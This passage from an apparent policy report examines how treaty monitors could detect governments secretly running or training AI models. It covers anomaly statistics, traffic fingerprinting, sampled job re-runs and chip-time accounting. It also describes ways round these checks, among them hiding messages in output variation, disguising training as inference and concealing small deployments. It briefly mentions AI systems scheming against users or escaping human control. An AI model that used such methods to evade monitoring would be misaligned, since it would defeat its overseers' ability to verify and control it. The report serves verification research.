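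CIA analysts could see a change in growth of several percentage points within a year or two, but even then the cause was unclear. Much of the drop in 1962 and 1963 came from bad harvests, and growth partly recovered afterwards. Most experts had expected a gentler slowdown. If a covert model had added half a point to growth, the effect would have been far too small for the analysts to find.

### What open-source investigators look for

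Investigators who work from public material may do better studying particular organisations than whole economies. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) examines how such investigators could detect AI systems acting outside human control. It draws on interviews with 14 experts and lists 12 observable traces. It excludes AI that people deliberately misuse, so it applies to a cheating government only by analogy.

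The most useful idea for a treaty is probably "capability-goal mismatch", in which someone uses state-level sophistication for a trivial objective. Monitors could look for a similar mismatch between results and resources. If an institute with 20 researchers and no declared computing solves a problem that defeats the best permitted models, monitors would have reason to ask how. Such a result would be a much more specific sign of undeclared AI than a good year for national productivity.

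Bollinger and colleagues write that investigators increasingly find it suspicious when a person has no online history, but that private people may leave few traces and AI can invent a false history. They therefore treat absence as a way to choose whom to examine more closely. Monitors could likewise look more closely at a well-known scientist who goes silent. They could also collect procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings fairly easily, at least in countries that publish them.

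Monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models would be little help, because a covert model on a government's own chips would send no such traffic. Some researchers think this traffic is the most reliable place to detect a runaway AI agent. Searching conversations that people post online would also be little help, because a covert model has no public users to post them. A British think tank searched more than 183,000 such conversations and found 698 credible incidents of AI systems scheming against their users.

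A developer can still expose a secret model through carelessness. In March 2026, Anthropic left material about Claude Mythos Preview in an unsecured data store, and outsiders learned of the model weeks before its announcement. A government project would probably guard its files better, but a similar mistake would do it far more harm.

The analogy works better for governments than for runaway AI in one respect. Practitioners told Bollinger and colleagues that analysts would struggle to guess an AI system's aims because they have no history to draw on. Analysts know a lot about what a rival government wants, which laboratories it trusts and what it has hidden before. But the practitioners also warned that AI companies exaggerate their systems' abilities for commercial reasons, and a government might do so for prestige. A government could therefore announce an impressive result without having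 a secret model, and the result itself may not be real.

The paper calls open-source intelligence "complementary, not primary" and recommends combining several signals, giving more weight to those that are hard to manipulate. Nobody has tested its methods on a real case of an AI system beyond human control, because nobody has confirmed such a case.

### From an anomaly to an inspection

How much should an anomaly raise a monitor's estimate that a rival has a covert project? Suppose the estimate starts at 5 per cent. Suppose the anomaly, such as an unexplained jump in a laboratory's results, appears 30 per cent of the time with a project and 10 per cent of the time without one.

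Imagine 1,000 such situations. In 50 of them there is a covert project, and 15 of those produce the anomaly. In the other 950 there is no project, but 95 produce the anomaly anyway. A monitor who sees it is therefore in one of 110 situations, only 15 of which involve a project:

15 ÷ (15 + 95) ≈ 14 per cent

Finding the anomaly raises the chance that the rival has a covert project from 5 per cent to nearly 15 per cent, so the rival probably still does not have one. If the monitor looks and finds no anomaly, the chance falls only to 3.9 per cent.

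Several signals together can be much stronger evidence than one alone. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19, and each anomaly that is three times as likely with a project as without one triples the first number.

| Independent anomalies | Odds of a covert project | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None yet considered | 1 to 19 | 5 per cent |
| One | 3 to 19 | 14 per cent |
| Two | 9 to 19 | 32 per cent |
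| Three | 27 to 19 | 59 per cent |
| Four | 81 to 19 | 81 per cent |

Combining anomalies works only if they would occur independently of one another. In practice they often share an innocent cause. A well-funded new research programme, for example, could produce more patents, better drugs and faster growth. Suppose that after the first anomaly, a second follows 80 per cent of the time if there is a secret project and 60 per cent if there isn't. Seeing both raises the chance of a project to 17 per cent, compared with 32 per cent if the anomalies were independent.

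Following more indicators also makes a false alarm more likely. If monitors follow 20 independent indicators, each with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will look suspicious when nobody is cheating. Monitors should decide in advance which combinations of indicators would count as evidence, and they should also record the indicators that stayed normal.

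A rare but specific signal can be worth more than several vague ones. If the small institute with the impossible result would appear 5 per cent of the time with a covert project and 0.1 per cent without one, seeing it would raise the estimated chance that a covert project exists from 5 to 72 per cent. False alarms may become more common as permitted AI improves. If the anomaly in the first example appeared 25 per cent of the time without a project, seeing it would raise the chance only to 6 per cent. All these rates are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

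Whether 14 per cent is enough to act on depends on the price of being wrong. Acting makes sense when:

Chance of a project > cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of missing a project)

If missing a secret project is ten times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, monitors should inspect a party once the chance that it has such a project exceeds 9 per cent. A false public accusation could wreck the agreement, and if that would be as bad as missing a project, monitors should not accuse anyone until the chance exceeds 50 per cent. At 14 per cent they should inspect but not accuse, and about six of every seven parties inspected would be innocent.

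The inspection can then provide evidence the anomaly could not. Suppose inspectors find proof in half of the cases where there is a project, and wrongly think they have found it in 1 per cent of the cases where there is none. A positive finding would raise the chance that there is a project from 14 to 89 per cent, while finding nothing would lower it to 7 per cent.

A surprising drug or proof is also easier to investigate than a rise in national productivity, because it comes from a particular laboratory that inspectors can visit. They could ask its scientists which models they used, check the computing records and have them repeat part of the work with a permitted model. If the permitted model could do the work, the suspicion would largely disappear. A failure would not prove that the scientists had used a secret model, since they might have had a good idea of their own.

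The laboratory's government might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal as a violation in itself and presume that the government has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Monitors could then prove a violation without showing that a covert model existed. But innocent governments also have military and commercial secrets, so the treaty would have to give them a way to answer inspectors' questions without revealing them.

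## Can covert use hide among permitted AI work?

A covert model in a declared data centre would look like ordinary AI to anyone who only counted chips and measured electricity use. Monitors could probably expose it by recording all the data that enters and leaves the site and re-running a random sample of the jobs. But nobody has built such a system, and governments are likely to ask for exemptions for their most secret computing.

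Suppose a state declares a data centre with 200,000 H100s. It uses 199,800 of them to serve customers with permitted models, and the other 200 to run 1,000 research agents on a covert model that it trained elsewhere. The model's weights arrive as a 2.5-terabyte file, which is not unusual for a large data centre. Inspectors find the declared number of chips, drawing about the expected amount of power. The state doesn't have to hide a building or undeclared chips, as it would at an undeclared site.

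### Telling training from inference

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that tells training from other work, which is not much help in detecting the use of a model that has already been trained. The program uses readings that Nvidia's chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. It was 98.2 per cent accurate, though this fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised cases. The method also assumes that the operator cannot falsify the readings, which a government with full control of its own machines might well do.

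An outside sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested each disguise on a detector trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth it caught 48 to 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule.

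Running a covert model is inference, and so is most of the permitted work around it. Even a perfect workload classifier would label both as inference. Baker and colleagues therefore consider this kind of classification too coarse to determine whether a particular use is allowed, and treat it as a supplement.

It would still catch a state that used its covert model to train a successor in a data centre declared for inference only, and it could catch an operator who reported weather simulations while running AI. The first case may get harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could come to look more alike.

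### Allowing only listed models

A treaty could instead require developers to register every model before anyone runs it, even inside the organisation that built it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, includes this among its example rules. The draft contains the most complete design for monitoring declared data centres.

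The developer would give monitors a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file even slightly produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Monitors could therefore recognise a listed model without having a copy of it.

An operator running a covert model would name a listed one in its reports, so monitors need a way to check which model actually did the work.

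*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware for AI chips that issues a signed receipt for each inference job, which could show that an approved model had produced the result. Baker and colleagues also describe chips that would block forbidden work. But the state that owns the chips can attack them in private for as long as it likes, and existing security features have a poor record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

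Cankaya therefore puts no trust in the AI chips and monitors the cables instead.

### Recording what goes in and out

The April 2026 Oxford paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes this part in detail. It proposes placing a device on each outside cable to calculate hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the passing data. The operator keeps the data, and only the hashes go to the monitors. Any later change to the data would show because the hashes would no longer match.

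Each side would suspect the other of tampering with such a device. The design therefore uses fused glass fibres to split the light in the cable, so that both sides receive the same signal. The operator can check that only hashes reach the monitors, and the monitors can check that the operator has not altered the hashes. The device also overwrites the spare fields in each packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, which removes two ways an operator could hide a message.

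This would catch a covert model's results on their way out, but not the computing itself. The Oxford paper estimates that an operator with 200,000 busy chips could still send out about 40 megabits a second of hidden messages in the normal variation of its models' answers. At four bytes per token, that is enough to carry everything 25,000 agents write. Better methods of re-running jobs could prevent most of this hidden traffic, but the paper describes trying to prevent all of it as futile.

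How much the remaining leak matters depends on what the state wants from the model. At one kilobit a second, a stolen 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second to send, but the work of thousands of programmers would be too much to send at that rate. A new model of 2.5 terabytes would take more than 600 years. A state that used its covert model to build a better one might therefore be unable to get the new model out of the monitored building, though it could still use it there.

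### Re-running a sample of jobs

Recording the traffic gives monitors something to check. In Cankaya's design, a check goes like this:

1. The monitors pick some of the recorded hashes at random.
2. The operator supplies the data behind them and says which model, software and chips did the work.
3. Three separate sets of computers repeat the job in a sealed room inside the data centre. The operator trusts one set, the monitors trust another, and a third party supplies the last.
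4. The computers compare their results with the recorded answer and with each other.
5. Only the verdict leaves the room.

If the operator names a listed model but the covert model wrote the answer, the listed model will almost certainly write something different when given the same job. The choice of jobs to check has to be unpredictable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which proposes a similar check against weight theft, points out that a cheater who could guess which answers would be checked would hide things in the others.

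The check also works only if an honest job gives the same answer twice, and AI models often don't. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose its most likely next token. This happens because chips round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on things like how many requests the chip is processing together.

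*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this variation is predictable. If the operator records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed at once, someone else can repeat the calculation down to the last bit. Cankaya did this for a model with four billion parameters, using a program that imitates several kinds of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. The exception was some software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which operators would have to avoid.

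If an operator mixed extra requests from a covert project with the declared ones, the rounding errors in the declared answers might no longer match the number of requests it had reported. A mismatch would be evidence of covert use.

### How many jobs would monitors have to check?

Let f be the fraction of recorded jobs that are forbidden. A single random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. So:

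Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If one job in 1,000 is forbidden, f is 0.001 and monitors need about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

| Jobs checked | Chance if 1 per cent are forbidden | Chance if 0.1 per cent are forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 300 | 95 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 3,000 | Almost 100 per cent | 95 per cent |
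| 10,000 | Almost 100 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

The formula does not include the total number of jobs. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks would cover about one request in six million. Monitors could also spread the checks over two months, at fifty a day, if the covert model kept running throughout. Two months is roughly the warning time left in the earlier example of a pause between two powers.

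This is very encouraging, but it slightly overstates how easy the monitors' job is. A cheater needs a certain number of chips, however many are declared. The 200 chips in the example are 0.1 per cent of one data centre, but only 0.002 per cent of 10 million declared chips. If monitors don't know which data centre to suspect, they need about 150,000 checks, and that number rises as the declared stock grows.

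A few important questions are harder still to find. If a state asked its covert model 100 questions a day among 17 billion ordinary requests, monitors would need to check about 500 million requests to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. Sampling by chip time instead of by request would work much better, because a codebreaking question might occupy hundreds of chips all day. The 200 chips take up 0.1 per cent of the data centre's chip time however many questions they answer.

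The formula also assumes that re-running a forbidden job always exposes it. If re-running exposed only half of them, monitors would need about 6,000 checks instead of 3,000.

False alarms could do more damage. Suppose one honest job in 1,000 fails the re-run because of a hardware fault or a missing software version. An honest operator would then have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 3,000 checks, the same as the cheater. The false alarm rate must be far below the share of forbidden jobs that monitors hope to find, which is why exact re-running is so valuable. Cankaya suggests that the parties test the system for typical faults in advance and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a cheater could blame every failure on a malfunction, or the treaty could collapse because a real malfunction was mistaken for cheating.

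Above all, the formula assumes complete records. If the covert jobs never enter the record, no number of checks will find them.

### Accounting for all chip time

An operator can try to show that its records are complete by accounting for every hour its chips were running. Scher and Thiergart describe how it would argue that, after subtracting the verified work, too little chip time remains for a violation. If verified work accounts for 190,000 of the 200,000 chips, the other 10,000 could still run 50,000 agents, so the operator would need to account for more of the chip time.

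A developer's declarations alone cannot reveal covert use hidden among permitted work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that reports 80 per cent inference and 20 per cent training while using the whole site for one large training run. Monitors need to measure what the chips did and compare it with what the declared jobs required.

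The second figure is hard to estimate because some operators use their chips far more efficiently than others. Suppose monitors assume that the chips run at 10 per cent of peak speed, but the operator has secretly reached 12 per cent. It can then finish all its declared work in five-sixths of the time, which frees the equivalent of 33,000 chips.

Monitors could assume that every operator achieves the best possible efficiency, but then many honest operators would have computing hours they could not explain. Baker and colleagues suggest giving those operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. They also concede that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. A deployment using 200 of 200,000 chips would almost certainly fall within that margin.

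A test of memory may work better against a small deployment, because a model has to be in memory to run. Monitors would fill a group of servers completely with random data, then ask for pieces of it at short notice. A server that had kept room for a covert model would answer late or not at all. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the chips' working memory and hours for the drives. To use the model again afterwards, the operator would have to reload it through a cable whose traffic is recorded, and explain 2.5 terabytes of incoming data.

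### What exists so far

Most of the system is still a proposal, although many of its components are already used elsewhere. For example, Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network.

| Part of the system | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Telling training from inference | Tests on real chips, in groups of up to eight | Tests on a real data centre |
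| Recording traffic | Commercial devices that copy and store it | The tamper-resistant version, which nobody has built |
| Exact re-running | A demonstration on a small model | A version fast enough for frontier models |
| Sealed audit room | Similar equipment for checking nuclear warheads | A version that can run AI models |
| Accounting for chip time | Early experiments with filling memory | A method precise enough for small deployments |

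The Oxford paper estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to demonstrate the recording device. Proving that it could withstand a government's best hackers would take much longer. The arrangement also depends on guards, cameras and inspections, since a single unrecorded cable or radio link would let the covert model's owner bypass the device.

### Government and military computing

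These checks are easiest to imagine in a commercial data centre, whose owner mainly wants to protect customers' data and its own models. A defence ministry or intelligence agency would risk more by allowing them, and the monitors may work for the country it is spying on.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country protect secrets by covering sensitive equipment and logging off its computers before inspectors come in. This compromise doesn't help when inspectors need to examine the computers themselves.

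Inspecting nuclear warheads is a closer comparison. Researchers built a system called CIVET that measures the radiation from a real warhead, analyses it with software that both sides developed, and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. Its hardware is simple enough for both sides to check. According to Cankaya, three decades of research have not produced a mutually trusted electronic system much more complicated than CIVET, and an audit room that can re-run a frontier model would be vastly more so. This is why the design uses three sets of computers that check one another.

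One argument for exempting military computing from monitoring is that monitoring could leak secrets. Requests to a military model could include war plans or the names of informants. Even a few leaked bits could matter if they showed a rival whether one of its codes had been broken. A sudden rise in activity at a command centre might reveal that an attack was coming, even if nobody read the requests. Monitoring equipment could also give a rival a way to sabotage the site. Without an exemption, governments might refuse to sign an agreement, and monitors would then have no access to commercial data centres either.

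The case against exempting some data centres from checks is that a cheater could run a covert model in one without disguising its work, since these places already do codebreaking, intelligence analysis and military planning. An exemption for 1 per cent of the world's computing at the end of 2025 would cover about 220,000 H100e, enough to run 1.1 million agents. The cheater could follow the rules everywhere else, so checks on commercial data centres would catch only those careless enough to run covert models there.

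The case against exemptions seems stronger for large ones than for small ones. The lowest estimate of what a cheater could hide at undeclared sites was 10,000 H100e, so exempting a few thousand chips would add little to what it could already do in secret. Monitors could hold a government to such a limit by counting the chips as they arrived and measuring the site's power from outside the fence. They could also use the power readings to check that the site was not training models. The exemption would have to apply to a fixed group of chips rather than to individual jobs, because otherwise an operator could label any request secret and run it in an ordinary data centre.

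A limit like this would prevent a government from running a huge secret AI workforce on exempt chips, but not from using them for codebreaking, which may need only a few hundred chips.

Cryptography might eventually reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. A military operator could use one to prove that a listed model had produced an answer, without revealing the question. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips, if the trend in the original tests holds.

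Researchers still have to make these proofs work despite the rounding errors of real chips. A proof also covers only the jobs the operator has recorded. To rule out others, monitors would still need recorders on the cables and tests of the memory, the measures a military would be least willing to allow.

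## Can agreements restrict use instead of training?

An agreement restricting AI use would work best on commercial products and worst on models that governments run for themselves. Unless it also limited training, it would let every party keep a powerful model in reserve and start using it within minutes.

Harack and colleagues conclude that deployment is generally harder to regulate than development, though states might prefer to restrict use if it were easier to see than training. One model can serve many people in many places, and the same answer may be legal for one person and illegal for another. For example, a security company and a criminal might both ask a model to find the flaws in the same program. Checking use also exposes far more private and secret information than checking training. Because even a little use could be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, monitors would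 have to examine a large share of people's requests. Most methods of proving that a model's answers are genuine also take many times longer than producing the answers.

The main alternative is the MIRI draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It caps new training, lets existing models keep running under monitoring, and lets owners keep up to 16 H100s unregistered. The table compares it with five rules on use. Two of these have no agreed text yet, so their entries are guesses about what negotiators will produce.

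| Rule | What it restricts | What a monitor could observe | What a violator could still do in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Chinese statement, 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | Automate part of the launch system |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons, due by 2028 | Weapons that choose and attack targets without a person | Weapons in use, wreckage | Install forbidden software shortly before a war |
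| EU AI Act | Selling AI or putting it into service without meeting safety duties | Products on the market, developers' reports | Run a model privately and report little about it |
| American testing bill, 2025 | Releasing an advanced model without taking part in government tests | Releases | Use the model for years without releasing it |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | AI that people cannot control | Incident reports, results of safety checks | Anything that nobody reports |
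| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, undeclared clusters above 16 H100e | Chips, data centres, training runs | Train or run a model at a site nobody has found |

### Promises about weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this its policy in 2022, so it gave up little by making the promise. The two presidents did not set up any way to check whether either country was keeping it.

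They also left open how much AI may do before a person decides. Suppose a model analyzes the radar data, reports an attack and recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide would formally be in control but might have to rely on its output. Even an inspector with full access to the launch system could not easily tell whether that broke the promise.

Two years later, governments took a first step towards rules on autonomous weapons, which the UN describes as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be binding. The parties decide by consensus, so a few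 governments can block an agreement. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one.

The same convention already has a rule that restricts use but not development. Its protocol on blinding lasers forbids armies to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but Scher and colleagues point out that it does not ban testing them. A rule like this can work without inspections because a blinded soldier is evidence of a violation. But the victim of a drone attack usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

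### Checking who controls a weapon

Inspectors could look for the answer inside the drone before anyone uses it. Many experts thought this was hopeless, since an inspector would have to read all of a weapon's software to be sure that no hidden AI could fire it, and no army would allow that. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, written for a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a more limited inspection:

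1. The owner divides the weapon's systems into closed parts, which inspectors may not examine, and open parts, which they may. The operating system would normally be closed, but the firing mechanism must be open.
2. The inspectors assume that every closed part contains AI.
3. They trace where the firing mechanism gets its commands. If any command can come from a closed part, they treat the weapon as AI-controlled. If every command comes through open parts from a person, the weapon passes.

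Inspectors could also look for AI chips and check which functions they control. To detect later changes to the software, they could keep a hash of it or attach a sensor that measures the computer's weak electromagnetic radiation. Different code produces different radiation, so a change in the radiation could reveal that the owner had altered the program. Mittelsteadt describes all of these as possibilities for engineers to study, not finished methods.

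In the Oxford study, Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about weapons inspections. They note that almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so armies may refuse even a limited inspection. An owner could also pass the inspection honestly and then let an AI system elsewhere send the order to fire by radio. The enemy could try to jam the signal, but jamming would not be a serious obstacle everywhere.

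Inspectors could instead ask an owner to show that a weapon's computer is too weak for full autonomy. But Ukraine's drones already run AI on chips far weaker than those in data centres, so an army might have to give up useful equipment to pass inspection.

The hardest problem is that the owner can replace the software after the inspectors leave. A 100-megabyte model takes eight seconds to copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. If the whole job takes a minute per drone, 100 technicians could convert 10,000 drones in less than two hours.

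A special chip might be able to lock a weapon to one approved model, but it would also block the routine updates that armies depend on. Another design would let inspectors check which model a weapon carried, perhaps even from its wreckage, without letting them copy the model. Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware, and Harack and colleagues think it might take several years of focused work. A third proposal, which needs no speculative technology, is for weapons to record their own decisions and for a neutral body to examine the records later, possibly years after the fighting. This might deter some misuse, but it could not warn a rival.

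Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

### Rules that apply when a model is released

Regulators find commercial products much easier to watch, because customers complain about them, researchers test them, journalists write about them and competitors analyse them. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on this. It places duties on companies that put AI on the EU market or into service there. For general-purpose models, the strictest duties apply to those that could pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, which is also the limit in the example treaty. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

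Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think the Act probably covers many models that a company never releases, because it counts a developer's "own use" as putting a system into service. Nobody has tested this reading. Even if it is right, they expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures. The detailed report on a model's abilities is due only when the model goes on the market.

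The Act excludes defence and national security, so it would not apply to a covert model that a government used only for those purposes.

The gap is wider in proposals that require tests before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an American bill introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy their most advanced models unless they took part in a government testing programme. But it defines deployment as giving someone access "outside the custody of the developer". The bill would also let officials demand the code, training data and weights of an unreleased model, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break this rule for years by using a powerful model internally, and that only a whistleblower or the model's eventual release would expose it.

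California and New York tried to close the gap in 2025 with laws that require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. New York also requires developers to register. But developers send only their own conclusions, not the test results behind them, and neither law gives regulators an independent way to check. A company can also change an internal model every day, because it has no customers who need a stable version. By the time a summary arrives, the model may have new tools and three more months of training.

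These laws would do little for a treaty between rivals, because the government that received the summaries could itself be running the covert model.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on common rules for AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to support the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), Britain's proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would ask for incident reports, independent safety checks and ways for people to step in. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027, before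 it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

Burnham was worried partly about what companies do before they release anything. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the prime minister reads from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government's AI research body. In the letter, the institute warns that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. A compact that applied only to released models would not cover this. Independent checks could, but only if the checkers were allowed to examine models and computing that a company or government had not announced.

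Incident reports would have a similar weakness, because if a model misbehaves in a secret government laboratory, the only people who know about it are those with the most reason to keep quiet. A company whose chatbot fails in public, by contrast, has little choice but to explain itself.

### Rules for data centres

In the Oxford study, Harack and colleagues are much more hopeful about AI that runs in data centres. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. States would have to install monitoring hardware and build at least one data centre that both sides trusted, where computers could check secret records without revealing them.

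An agreement could allow only models that had passed certain tests to run, limit how much computing anyone used on a single question, or reserve help with hacking for approved security companies. An operator would declare in advance which model it would run, on which chips and for what purposes. Monitors would later check a random sample of the answers against that declaration, much as they would re-run a sample of jobs. They would also have to judge what each answer was for, which is harder than confirming which model wrote it.

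But Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods show nothing about what happens on chips that monitors don't already supervise. A rule on use would therefore still require monitors to find and count the world's AI chips, including those at hidden sites, as a limit on training would. Monitors would also have to examine what people did with the chips.

### A training cap that leaves existing models running

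To avoid judging uses at all, the MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit in the example treaty. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Within 120 days, every country would have to move all clusters above 16 H100e into declared buildings, where monitors would watch them continuously.

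The agreement would let companies keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of these cannot be recalled because their developers published the weights, but the agreement would limit any further training of these models to 10^23 operations.

Restrictions on training would be much simpler to monitor than restrictions on use. Training needs far faster connections between chips than inference does, so monitors could require slow cables that make large training runs impractical but barely affect ordinary service. If monitors could not confirm what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Scher and colleagues consider it "much easier" to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous.

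An agreement that restricts only training works only if existing models are safe enough for almost any use. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought they were, because those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That assumption looks much weaker now that AI may be making Anthropic's research go 1.7 times as fast. An agreement that began today would have to either ban some models that companies already use or control what people do with them. Scher and colleagues foresaw this, writing that once running a model could cause a catastrophe, or a model could do much of the work of AI research, states would have to control both training and inference, with more intrusive monitoring.

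### The case for restricting use

A limit on training is crude because it would block large harmless models along with dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues' cap on training has this problem because it uses computing as a stand-in for a model's abilities, so officials would have to grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A rule on use can forbid an attack on a power station and still let a hospital run the same model.

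Training limits also become weaker as methods improve. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap could last only a few years without restrictions on research, so their draft bans much of the work on better training methods. Governments would have to watch thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. A ban on automated nuclear launches or AI-run hacking would not need this monitoring, because it would apply no matter how little computing the model's training used.

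Restricting use instead of training might also reduce secrecy, because states would have less reason to hide a powerful model if training it were legal. Their rivals could learn roughly what the model could do, build defences and train something similar. A state that then broke the rules on use would face opponents with comparable models and might gain little. But this argument depends on states declaring their best models, and a state that planned to misuse one would have good reason to keep it secret.

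Restricting use instead of training also assumes that the danger comes from what people do with AI. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about AI escaping human control, which could happen while a developer is testing a model it doesn't intend to misuse. A rule that applies only once the model is in use would come too late to prevent such an escape.

Negotiators could also choose to ban only what they can detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement on the same principle might forbid states from selling dangerous models or using them to automate whole industries, because both would be conspicuous. It would still allow states to use the models for codebreaking and intelligence analysis.

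### A model held in reserve

The most serious objection to restricting only use is that the model would already exist. Suppose a state legally trains the model from the earlier examples, whose weights take up 2.5 terabytes, and promises not to use it for hacking or weapons research. Copying the weights into a data centre over a 100-gigabit connection takes a little over three minutes. If the state has 100,000 H100e there, it could be running 500,000 agents the same day.

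Under a cap on training, the state would have to train the model before using it. How long that took would depend on what else the agreement had let the state keep.

| What the state has when it breaks the agreement | Time until the model is at work |
|---|---|
| A trained model and the chips to run it | Minutes to hours |
| 1 million H100e but no model | About 9 days of training |
| 100,000 H100e but no model | About 90 days of training |
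| No AI chips and no factories to make them | Perhaps a decade or more |

The two middle rows use the training run of 3 × 10^26 operations from the earlier example. They exclude any experiments the state would need to work out how to train the model, which would increase the figures. The last row gives the estimate by Scher and colleagues for a world that had dismantled its chips and the industry that makes them.

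A training cap therefore gives rivals more warning, but perhaps only a week or two if the state controls a million chips. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. Their draft would let the agreement's governing council limit the production of new chips and, once the technology existed, switch chips off remotely. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would generally have to agree, so either could block the shutdown of its own chips. The other side would then have to rely on sanctions or, in the end, on attacking the data centres. It would at least know where the chips were, because they would be concentrated in declared buildings.

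An agreement on use could gain some time by restricting access to the models. Harack and colleagues describe monitored data centres that keep a model's weights encrypted, possibly with keys from both the state and its rival. If running the model required both keys, the state could not suddenly put it to a forbidden use on its own unless it had kept an unencrypted copy or could train a replacement. Monitors could rule out a copy only if they had supervised the data centre since before training began, which they could not have done for a model trained in secret.

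## How far can monitoring of use relax the demands on detecting training?

Monitoring the use of covert models lowers the demands on detecting their training less than one might expect. To catch 90 per cent of cheaters without detecting use, monitors can miss only 10 per cent of secret training runs. If they have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the use in time, they can miss 20 per cent. If the chance is 25 per cent, they can miss only 13 per cent. A state that hid its training well is also likely to be good at hiding the model's use.

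### When is verification good enough?

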